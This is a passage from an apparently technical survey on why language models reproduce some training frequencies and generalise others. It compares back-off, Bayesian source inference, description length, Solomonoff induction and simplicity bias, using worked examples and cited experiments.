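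Simple frequency matching predicts a much smaller drop. If the model gave a bare wrong answer to a tenth of new problems and solved the rest as before, its accuracy would be 0.9 × 74.0 = 66.6%. With greedy decoding, we might expect no drop, since 90% of the training solutions were correct.

One possible reason is that greedy decoding chooses one token at a time. Worked solutions begin in many ways, often with a name from the problem, so each opening word may have only a small probability. Every bare answer begins with "The", so "The" can be the most probable first token even though bare answers are rare, just as "18" could be more probable than "19" as the start of a year. Once the model has written "The answer is" directly after the question, it has to produce a number without working through the steps, and in the fine-tuning data the number at that point was always wrong. If this explains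 the whole drop, at least a quarter of the model's answers must be bare, because 18.6 lost points are 25% of 74.0. Counting the bare answers in the output would test the idea.

The share of wrong answers doesn't determine accuracy by itself. Arpit also trained a model on the same wrong solutions but added irrelevant sentences and misleading hints to all the training questions. Its accuracy on ordinary test problems was 63.4%, eight points higher than without the additions.

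The missing reasoning may have done more damage than the wrong numbers. Arpit first tried changing one arithmetic operation in a worked solution and carrying the error through to the end. He reports, without giving figures, that the model was surprisingly robust even when a very high share of solutions had such errors. He did not test correct answers without reasoning, which would have separated the two effects.

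Training on wrong solutions can even help if they include reasoning. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small base models on step-by-step solutions from a stronger model, and in one dataset they kept only solutions with a wrong final answer. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B solved 12% of the test problems before fine-tuning, 17% after training on correct solutions written by people, and up to 23% after training on the stronger model's wrong solutions. If the frequency of right final answers in that last dataset had carried over to new problems, the model trained on it would have solved none of them.

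Chandra and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that text from a similar model is easier for the network to learn, and they found that rewording the human solutions with a language model also improved results. The second is that a solution with a wrong final answer usually contains many correct steps.

The second reason is compatible with frequency matching if the model matches the frequencies of steps instead of final answers. Suppose every training solution has ten steps, one of them wrong, with the mistake in a different place each time. A model that matches these frequencies gives the right step a probability of 90% at each point. If it samples, it gets all ten steps right about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), although no training solution did. With greedy decoding, which Chandra and colleagues used, it would take the right step every time.

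Real mistakes are less evenly spread, and correct solutions can still be much better training data. In the Countdown task, a model has to reach a target number by combining three or four given numbers. The models could hardly do this before fine-tuning. Gemma-2-2B solved 16% of new problems after training on solutions with wrong answers and 36% after training on correct ones. The two other models showed similar gaps.

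## Accounts of generalisation beyond the observed text

Models carry some training frequencies over to new inputs but not others, and the training loss alone doesn't explain which. Researchers have proposed that a model counts what followed shorter strings, that it infers what kind of author is writing, that it compresses its training text, or that neural networks favour simple functions. All four allow a 70/30 split after "Settlers founded Ostley in" if the corpus repeats the sentence often enough. They differ mainly in their predictions for new contexts, such as an entry about a new town in a corpus where a town's founding year usually matches the year of either its charter or its church.

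### Counts after shorter strings

Before neural networks, most language models were tables of counts. If a five-word string never occurred in the corpus, a program could drop the first word, count what followed the remaining four, and repeat this until it found a string that did occur. This is called back-off. A related method, interpolation, always averages the two:

P(next) = λ × (frequency after the long string) + (1 − λ) × P(next after the shorter string).

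On the Ostley corpus, back-off gives exactly 70% to 1847 and 30% to 1852. Interpolation with a λ of 0.9 gives 63% to 1847, 27% to 1852, and about 10% to other words that can follow "in", assuming each year follows "in" 0.1% of the time. The transformers that Zucchet and colleagues trained similarly gave some probability to other continuations.

Back-off does badly on a new town called Marwick, because every string that contains "Marwick" is new. The program falls back to counting what follows "in" and predicts "the" rather than a year. It also can't copy the charter's year from earlier in the entry, because that year is different for every town. Such copying explained why two OLMo-2 models agreed in many rare contexts.

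Neural networks sometimes behave as if they were backing off to shorter contexts. Ranga and colleagues' model of written-out numbers stopped too often after an initial "one", apparently because longer numbers often end in that word.

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, tested small transformers in settings where backing off sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. Each sequence came from a new artificial language with 64 tokens, in which the next token depends only on the current one. In one family of languages, the same tokens tend to be common after every token, while another family has no such shared tendency. Feder and Urbanke examined predictions made just after a token first appeared in a sequence, when the earlier text contained no example of what follows it. A predictor that backs off would then use the overall frequencies of the tokens so far.

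In the family with shared popular tokens, these frequencies worked well if individual tokens deviated little from the shared tendency. When the deviations were largest, a predictor based on the frequencies had a loss 0.211 bits higher than the best possible predictor after 64 tokens, compared with 0.012 bits higher for the transformer (a bit is 0.69 nats). In the family without a shared tendency, using the frequencies was worse than giving every token equal probability, which is nearly what the transformer did. The transformers therefore used other contexts only when these were informative. The counts came from the prompt, so the experiment shows how a trained network uses its context and doesn't test back-off to counts in a training corpus.

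### Inferring the source

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that a model infers a hidden source. They wanted to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. For instance, GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability after "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was".

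In their theory, every training document has a hidden property that stays the same throughout, such as being a biography that moves from name to nationality. Predicting the later sentences well requires inferring this property from the earlier ones. If we call the property a source, the best prediction is

P(next | context) = Σ P(next | context, source) × P(source | context),

summed over all sources. On the Ostley corpus, this gives 70/30 if 70% of the sentences come from sources that always write 1847 and the rest from sources that always write 1852.

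For a new town, the prediction depends on the rest of the context. Suppose 70% of authors usually take the founding year from the charter and 30% from the church. Each author writes several entries in a row and follows their usual rule 90% of the time. If the first entry gives the church's year, the odds that its author uses the church rule rise from 3:7 to (3 × 0.9):(7 × 0.1), or 27:7, which is a probability of 79%. After a second such entry, the odds are 243:7, or 97%.

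| Earlier entries in the document | Probability of the church rule | Church's year next, averaging over rules | Church's year next, using only the likelier rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 34% | 10% |
| One with the church's year | 79% | 74% | 90% |
| Two with the church's year | 97% | 88% | 90% |

*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) raises the possibility, shown in the last column, that a model commits to one hypothesis instead of averaging over several. Averaging gives a lower expected cross-entropy loss. On the first entry, the loss is 0.641 nats with averaging and 0.852 for a model that commits to the charter rule.

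Each entry with the church's year divides the odds of the charter rule by nine, so a few such entries make that rule very unlikely. Xie and colleagues prove a similar result for prompts, which is harder because a prompt, unlike an ordinary document, strings together separate examples. A jump between examples from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" is unlikely in any biography. The right source still becomes the most probable if each example provides more evidence about the source than these jumps can obscure. The proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly and that the training data includes the right source.

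### Tests with a known best prediction

Nobody knows the sources of natural text or their probabilities, but with artificial data researchers can calculate the best prediction and compare a network's prediction with it. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) used sequences that reveal a random one-to-one mapping between 20 inputs and 20 outputs, one pair at a time. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such mappings and training covered 100,000, so memorising particular mappings could not help. For a new input, the best prediction divides the probability equally among the outputs that have not yet appeared. After 15 pairs, for example, each of the remaining five gets 20%.

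The transformer's average total variation distance from the best prediction was 0.027. Simple feed-forward networks of similar size did far worse. In a different task, the networks had to recall which of 16 items went with a cue. A transformer got 100% right, Mamba (a newer design that processes text with a running memory) got 97.8%, and an LSTM (an older recurrent design) got 0.5%, no better than chance. Cross-entropy has the same minimum for all these networks, so the architecture must affect how close they get to it.

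Deeper transformers predicted better in another of Feder and Urbanke's tests. Each of 16 tokens stood for a pair of hidden values that changed independently. The assignment of tokens to pairs differed in every sequence, so the network had to infer it from the context. After 1,024 tokens, the best possible predictor lost 0.038 bits per token compared with one that knew the whole source. Eight-layer transformers lost 0.040 bits. Two-layer transformers lost 0.134–0.143, slightly more than the 0.124 bits lost by a predictor that ignored the hidden pairs. The larger models also had more training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

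A Bayesian predictor can be badly wrong if the true source is not among those it considers. When Feder and Urbanke scrambled the token labels in a way that never occurred in training, the ideal predictor for the training data lost 2.30 bits per token after 1,024 tokens, and the transformer lost 2.31. The transformer made roughly the errors we would expect from a predictor that treated the new sequences like those in its training data.

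Other work supports parts of this account. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) found that small transformers extended such inference to contexts held out of training. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes how a network can make such inferences for tasks it has memorised, by looking up the prediction for each task and mixing these predictions in proportion to the evidence.

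The evidence from large language models is weaker. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested a condition that any Bayesian predictor must meet when the order of the examples doesn't matter. In the town example, the church's year starts with a probability of 34%. If the model samples the first entry itself, it writes the church's year 34% of the time, and the probability of that year for the next entry rises to 74%. The other 66% of the time, that probability falls to 14%. The average is still 34%, because text the model made up contains no new information about the author. The language models in the study met this condition over short runs of their own output but drifted from it over longer ones.

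Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, treat base models as mixtures of unstated speakers. In their test, seven pairs of models, each a base model and its instruction-tuned version, continued dialogues from five collections. The base models gave human replies about the same average probability per token as their own replies, while the instruction-tuned versions gave their own replies much higher probabilities than human ones. This is good evidence that base models reproduce human variety better, but it doesn't show that they infer who is speaking, since a model could pass the same test without representing speakers.

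The experiments on style and warnings also only partly fit source inference. Models trained on newspapers and novels still preferred the newspapers' claims when the question was written like a novel. Warnings that a document was false had little effect on later answers.

### Simulators, predictors and imitators

Writers on AI safety have extended source inference into the "simulators" view, which treats a base model as a simulator of whatever process might have produced the text, including authors, their characters, and computer programs. A character may have goals, but these are not the model's goals, and the model can continue a story to the character's defeat as easily as to victory. Later training makes one helpful character much more probable without removing the others.

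This view predicts the same split as source inference for a repeated context with a 70/30 conflict, and the continuation that a likely author would write for a new context. Some imaginable author could have written almost any output, so it is too easy to explain results this way after the fact. Feder and Urbanke's tests are more convincing because they fixed the sources and their probabilities before measuring the network.

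Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argued in the essay "GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators" (2023) that predicting a text can be harder than producing it. A system trained on human text may therefore need more ability than the humans who wrote it, contrary to what some people had assumed. Suppose a web page lists the product of two large primes and then the primes themselves. Its author only had to choose two primes and multiply them, while a model that predicts the page from left to right has to factor the product. Similarly, a scientist reports the result of an experiment, but a model has to predict it from the description of the method.

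The argument is correct about the minimum of cross-entropy. When a text gives the product of two primes and then its factors, the product determines the right continuation, so the lowest loss requires giving that continuation nearly 100% probability. A network that can't factor the number treats many such contexts alike and spreads its probability over plausible primes.

A common reply is that the difficulty of the prediction task puts no limit on a model's ability, but doesn't show how much ability training produces. A trigram model trained on the same task would never learn to factor numbers. The word "imitator" also remains accurate in one sense, because text sampled from a perfect predictor would have the same distribution as the human text, whatever computation produced it.

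Real models don't predict perfectly, so their own output soon becomes a context that human writers would rarely produce. If the KL divergence of the model's distribution from that of human writers is only 0.01 nats per token, it adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. A typical text of that length from the model is then about 22,000 times less probable under the human distribution than under the model's. What the model writes next depends on how it generalises.

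### Compression and description length

Compression offers another reason to expect a model to find rules that extend to new text. Imagine sending a corpus to someone who has no copy of it. We could first send a model, and then send the corpus in a code based on the model's probabilities. The total is the two-part description length,

L(M) + L(D | M),

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and L(D | M) is the number needed to describe the data with its help. A standard method called arithmetic coding uses about −log₂ *q* bits for a token with probability *q*. L(D | M) is therefore the training loss summed over the corpus, in bits.

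Minimum description length predicts frequency matching only after a context has occurred often enough that recording the exact share shortens the total description. Encoding the years in ten Ostley sentences takes 8.8 bits at 70/30 and 10 bits at 50/50. Specifying a share to the nearest percentage point takes about 7 bits, so with ten sentences the even split gives the shorter total description. With 1,000 sentences in the same proportions, encoding the years at 70/30 takes 119 fewer bits than at 50/50, far more than the 7 bits needed to specify the share.

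A preference for shorter descriptions favours a shared rule for new towns. Suppose the founding years of 1,000 towns all fall within one century. Listing them separately takes about 6,640 bits. If every year is either the charter's or the church's, in a 70/30 ratio, recording which one applies to each town takes only 881 bits, plus the bits needed to describe the two rules. The total is shorter than the list if the rules take less than about 5,700 bits. The same description predicts a 70/30 split between the charter's and the church's year for a new town.

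If the 300 entries that don't match the charter gave arbitrary years instead, describing those years would take about 2,000 more bits. This suggests that a network might discount unsystematic errors more than consistent ones. But in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small transformers on maths problems with both correct answers and answers from a false rule. Giving the false rule more constants, which makes it longer to describe, did not make correct answers more probable relative to that rule's possible outputs.

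Ordinary training, however, minimises L(D | M) without counting L(M). The loss leaves out, for example, the 2 gigabytes that a billion parameters take up at 16 bits each. A network that memorises the corpus can therefore have a very low loss even if describing the network takes more bits than the corpus.

A sender can transmit the corpus without the trained parameters. Sender and receiver start with the same untrained network. The sender encodes one batch of text, both train on it, and they use the updated network to code the next batch. The total length is the sum of the losses on each batch before the network trains on it, plus a short description of the training procedure. Networks that learn useful patterns quickly therefore give shorter codes. However, this total is the length of one particular code, which may not be the shortest possible.

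### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction applies the idea of short descriptions to every program that could have produced the text so far. A program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so a program that is ten bits longer gets 1/1,024 of the weight. The probability of a given next symbol is the total weight of the programs that continue with that symbol, divided by the total weight of all programs that fit the text. No computer can calculate this exactly, because no general method can determine what every program will eventually output.

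If a sequence is random with a 70/30 split between two continuations, the predictions of Solomonoff induction converge to 70/30 rather than to a single answer. A theorem limits the sum of the expected squared errors over the whole sequence to about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest description of the true distribution, plus a constant, so the total error is small when the distribution is simple.

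Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, argue that language models approximate this ideal. They turn a trained model into a program that reproduces a text. The program consists of the model's parameters, the compressed text, the number of decoding steps and a random seed. Since the parameters are fixed after training, Wan and Mei build them into the computer that runs the program and stop counting their length. The remaining program gets shorter as the model's loss on the text falls, so the weight of these programs gets closer to Solomonoff's total.

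This mostly restates that log loss is a code length. We could build any predictor into the computer, including a table that memorises the corpus, and its length would not be counted either. Solomonoff's theory allows different computers, but the code lengths they give can differ by as much as the length of the program built into one of them, which here is the whole model. Wan and Mei also prove only that their weight is a lower bound on Solomonoff's. The prediction depends on the ratio of two Solomonoff weights, which can be very different from the ratio of their lower bounds.

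In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) reject the claim that language models estimate Solomonoff induction. They argue that cross-entropy fits the conditional probabilities in the data and does not weight programs by length. They also tested 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on digit sequences generated by simple programs.

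The test compares each model with a simple code that predicts symbols from their counts so far. If a mixture of predictors gives this code a weight of 10%, the mixture's probability for any sequence is at least a tenth of the code's, so its total log loss is at most log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits higher. After 24 symbols, the best language model's total loss was 4.5 bits higher than the code's, the median model's 36.5 bits higher and the worst model's 128 bits higher.

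That is good evidence that these models are not close to one particular kind of mixture. It doesn't rule out a mixture that gives the code a smaller weight, and the three best models did settle at 7 to 13 bits behind over 256 symbols. The unusual format may also be part of the problem, since the models gave some probability to tokens outside the sequences' alphabet.

### Simple functions in neural networks

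Even if the loss doesn't reward short descriptions, a network might favour simple functions because of its architecture and training algorithm. With seven yes-or-no inputs, there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions that answer yes or no. If random parameters made every function equally likely, the function that always answers "yes" would almost never appear. In experiments by Valle-Pérez and co-authors, simple functions appeared far more often than that. Krestnikov cites these experiments among the evidence for a bias towards simple functions.

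If ten different paragraphs precede the Ostley sentences, simplicity bias predicts that a network will at first split its probability roughly 70/30 between the two years after any paragraph, including a new one. The network will move towards memorising which year follows which paragraph only if it trains on the same text for long enough. For the town entries, simplicity bias predicts that the network will extend the simplest rule that fits the data reasonably well.

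Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied this choice by training transformers on sequences of coloured balls drawn from a fixed set of urns, each with its own mix of colours. They compared the transformers' predictions with those of two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor treats the balls as coming from one of the training urns and infers which one. The generalising predictor allows any mix of colours, and gives each colour a probability proportional to its count in the sequence plus one.

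For example, suppose each training urn had either 90% or 10% red balls, and the rest were white. After six red draws and four white ones, a 90% red urn is 81 times as likely as a 10% red urn, so the memorising predictor assigns red a probability of 89%. The generalising predictor assigns it 7/12, or 58%. If the balls actually come from a new urn with 60% red balls, the generalising predictor is much closer to the true probability.

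In the experiments, transformers behaved like the memorising predictor when there were few training urns and like the generalising predictor when there were many. With an intermediate number, they first generalised and later switched to memorising. The same happened in two other tasks, linear regression and classification.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the switch as a trade-off between loss and complexity. Memorising every urn is more complex but predicts the training data better. In a simplified version, suppose the memorising solution takes 500 more nats to describe and lowers the loss by 0.01 nats per sequence. The total reduction in loss then outweighs the added complexity after 50,000 sequences. Adding more urns increases the added complexity and shrinks the reduction in loss per sequence, so the time until the switch grows more than in proportion to the number of urns. Using this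 trade-off and only three fitted parameters, they predicted the transformers' outputs very closely throughout training.

The close fit supports a trade-off of this form, but Wurgaft and colleagues assume the simplicity bias instead of testing it separately. The main difficulty with the idea is that simplicity depends on the network. Recalling one of 16 items was easy for a transformer and impossible for the LSTM that Agarwal and colleagues trained. A measure of simplicity that ignored the architecture would have predicted the same result for both. Networks can also memorise random labels, so sufficiently strong training pressure can override any preference for simple functions.

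A network can also learn a simple rule that is wrong. If the charter's year is usually right, the network might never learn the exceptions, much as Xun's models followed the trend in the observations when the experiments contradicted it.

### Valid strings without frequencies

A separate theory concerns when an algorithm can produce new valid strings, regardless of how often it produces each one. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's model of language generation in the limit, an opponent secretly chooses a language (an infinite set of strings) from a known collection and lists its strings one by one. After each string, the algorithm must produce one of its own. It succeeds if, after some finite time, every string it produces belongs to the language and has not yet been listed.

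An algorithm can do this without ever identifying the language. Suppose the possible languages are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on, and the opponent has listed 6, 12 and 24. The language could be the multiples of 1, 2, 3 or 6. All of these contain 30, so 30 is a safe answer.

*Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (Li and Zhang, 2026) studies the case where the opponent may also list strings from outside the language. If one of the three numbers could be wrong, the language could also be the multiples of 4 or of 12, with 6 as the error. Then 30 is no longer safe, but 36 still is.

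Li and Zhang prove that allowing one wrong string makes some collections impossible to generate under two stricter definitions of success. Both require the algorithm to succeed by a time that is the same for every order of listing, and one requires that time to be the same for every language too. Allowing any larger fixed number of wrong strings makes no further collections impossible. Li and Zhang also cite a result that, when the errors never end, an algorithm can handle every countable collection of languages if and only if the share of wrong strings falls to zero.

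Frequencies play no part in this theory, because the opponent lists each string only once. Seven of the ten Ostley sentences give the wrong year, 1847, so a model that matches their frequencies writes a false sentence 70% of the time and would fail. An algorithm that never mentioned Ostley could succeed, since it only has to produce some of the valid strings. The guarantee for all countable collections also doesn't cover a corpus in which the share of wrong strings never falls.

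The theory therefore shows that producing only valid text is a different goal from matching the corpus, and is sometimes achievable even when the corpus contains errors. It reveals little about what a transformer learns from cross-entropy, because it assumes an algorithm that is given the possible languages in advance and has unlimited time and computing power.

### Whether frequency matching and generalisation compete

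A network may be able to both reproduce its training data and learn rules that work elsewhere. On this account, the loss determines its predictions for repeated contexts, while its inductive bias (its tendency to learn some functions rather than others that fit equally well) determines its predictions for other contexts.

There is good evidence that models with the same loss can generalise quite differently. On Xie and colleagues' artificial dataset, larger models learned tasks from prompts more accurately than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss. In the experiments on Negation Neglect, two models had the same loss on new documents like those used in training, but one affirmed a false claim in chats and the other denied it.

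When training data keep coming from new sources, a model may have to generalise to match their frequencies. In Feder and Urbanke's experiments, every sequence came from a newly drawn source, so a network could not lower its loss by memorising particular sources. The predictor with the lowest expected loss was also the best one for a new source of the same kind.

The two goals do compete in the urn experiments, where the same urns recurred during training. The memorising predictor had the lower training loss, and a network that moved towards it became worse at predicting new urns. This conflict depends on whether the network can recognise the source that produced a sequence. Looking only at repeated contexts would miss it, because a single sequence of draws may never recur exactly.

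Zhang and Chen's experiment on combining facts is a less clear case of competition, because chance frequencies explained only part of the lost accuracy.

Inductive bias also affects predictions in repeated contexts. When a context has occurred only a few times or the network has had little training, the predictions still depend heavily on similar contexts. The loss affects new contexts too, because the network uses the same parameters for both. The division between the effects of loss and inductive bias is therefore only approximate, and it shifts during training. In a corpus with few distinct sources, longer training could improve the match to each of them while worsening predictions about a new source.
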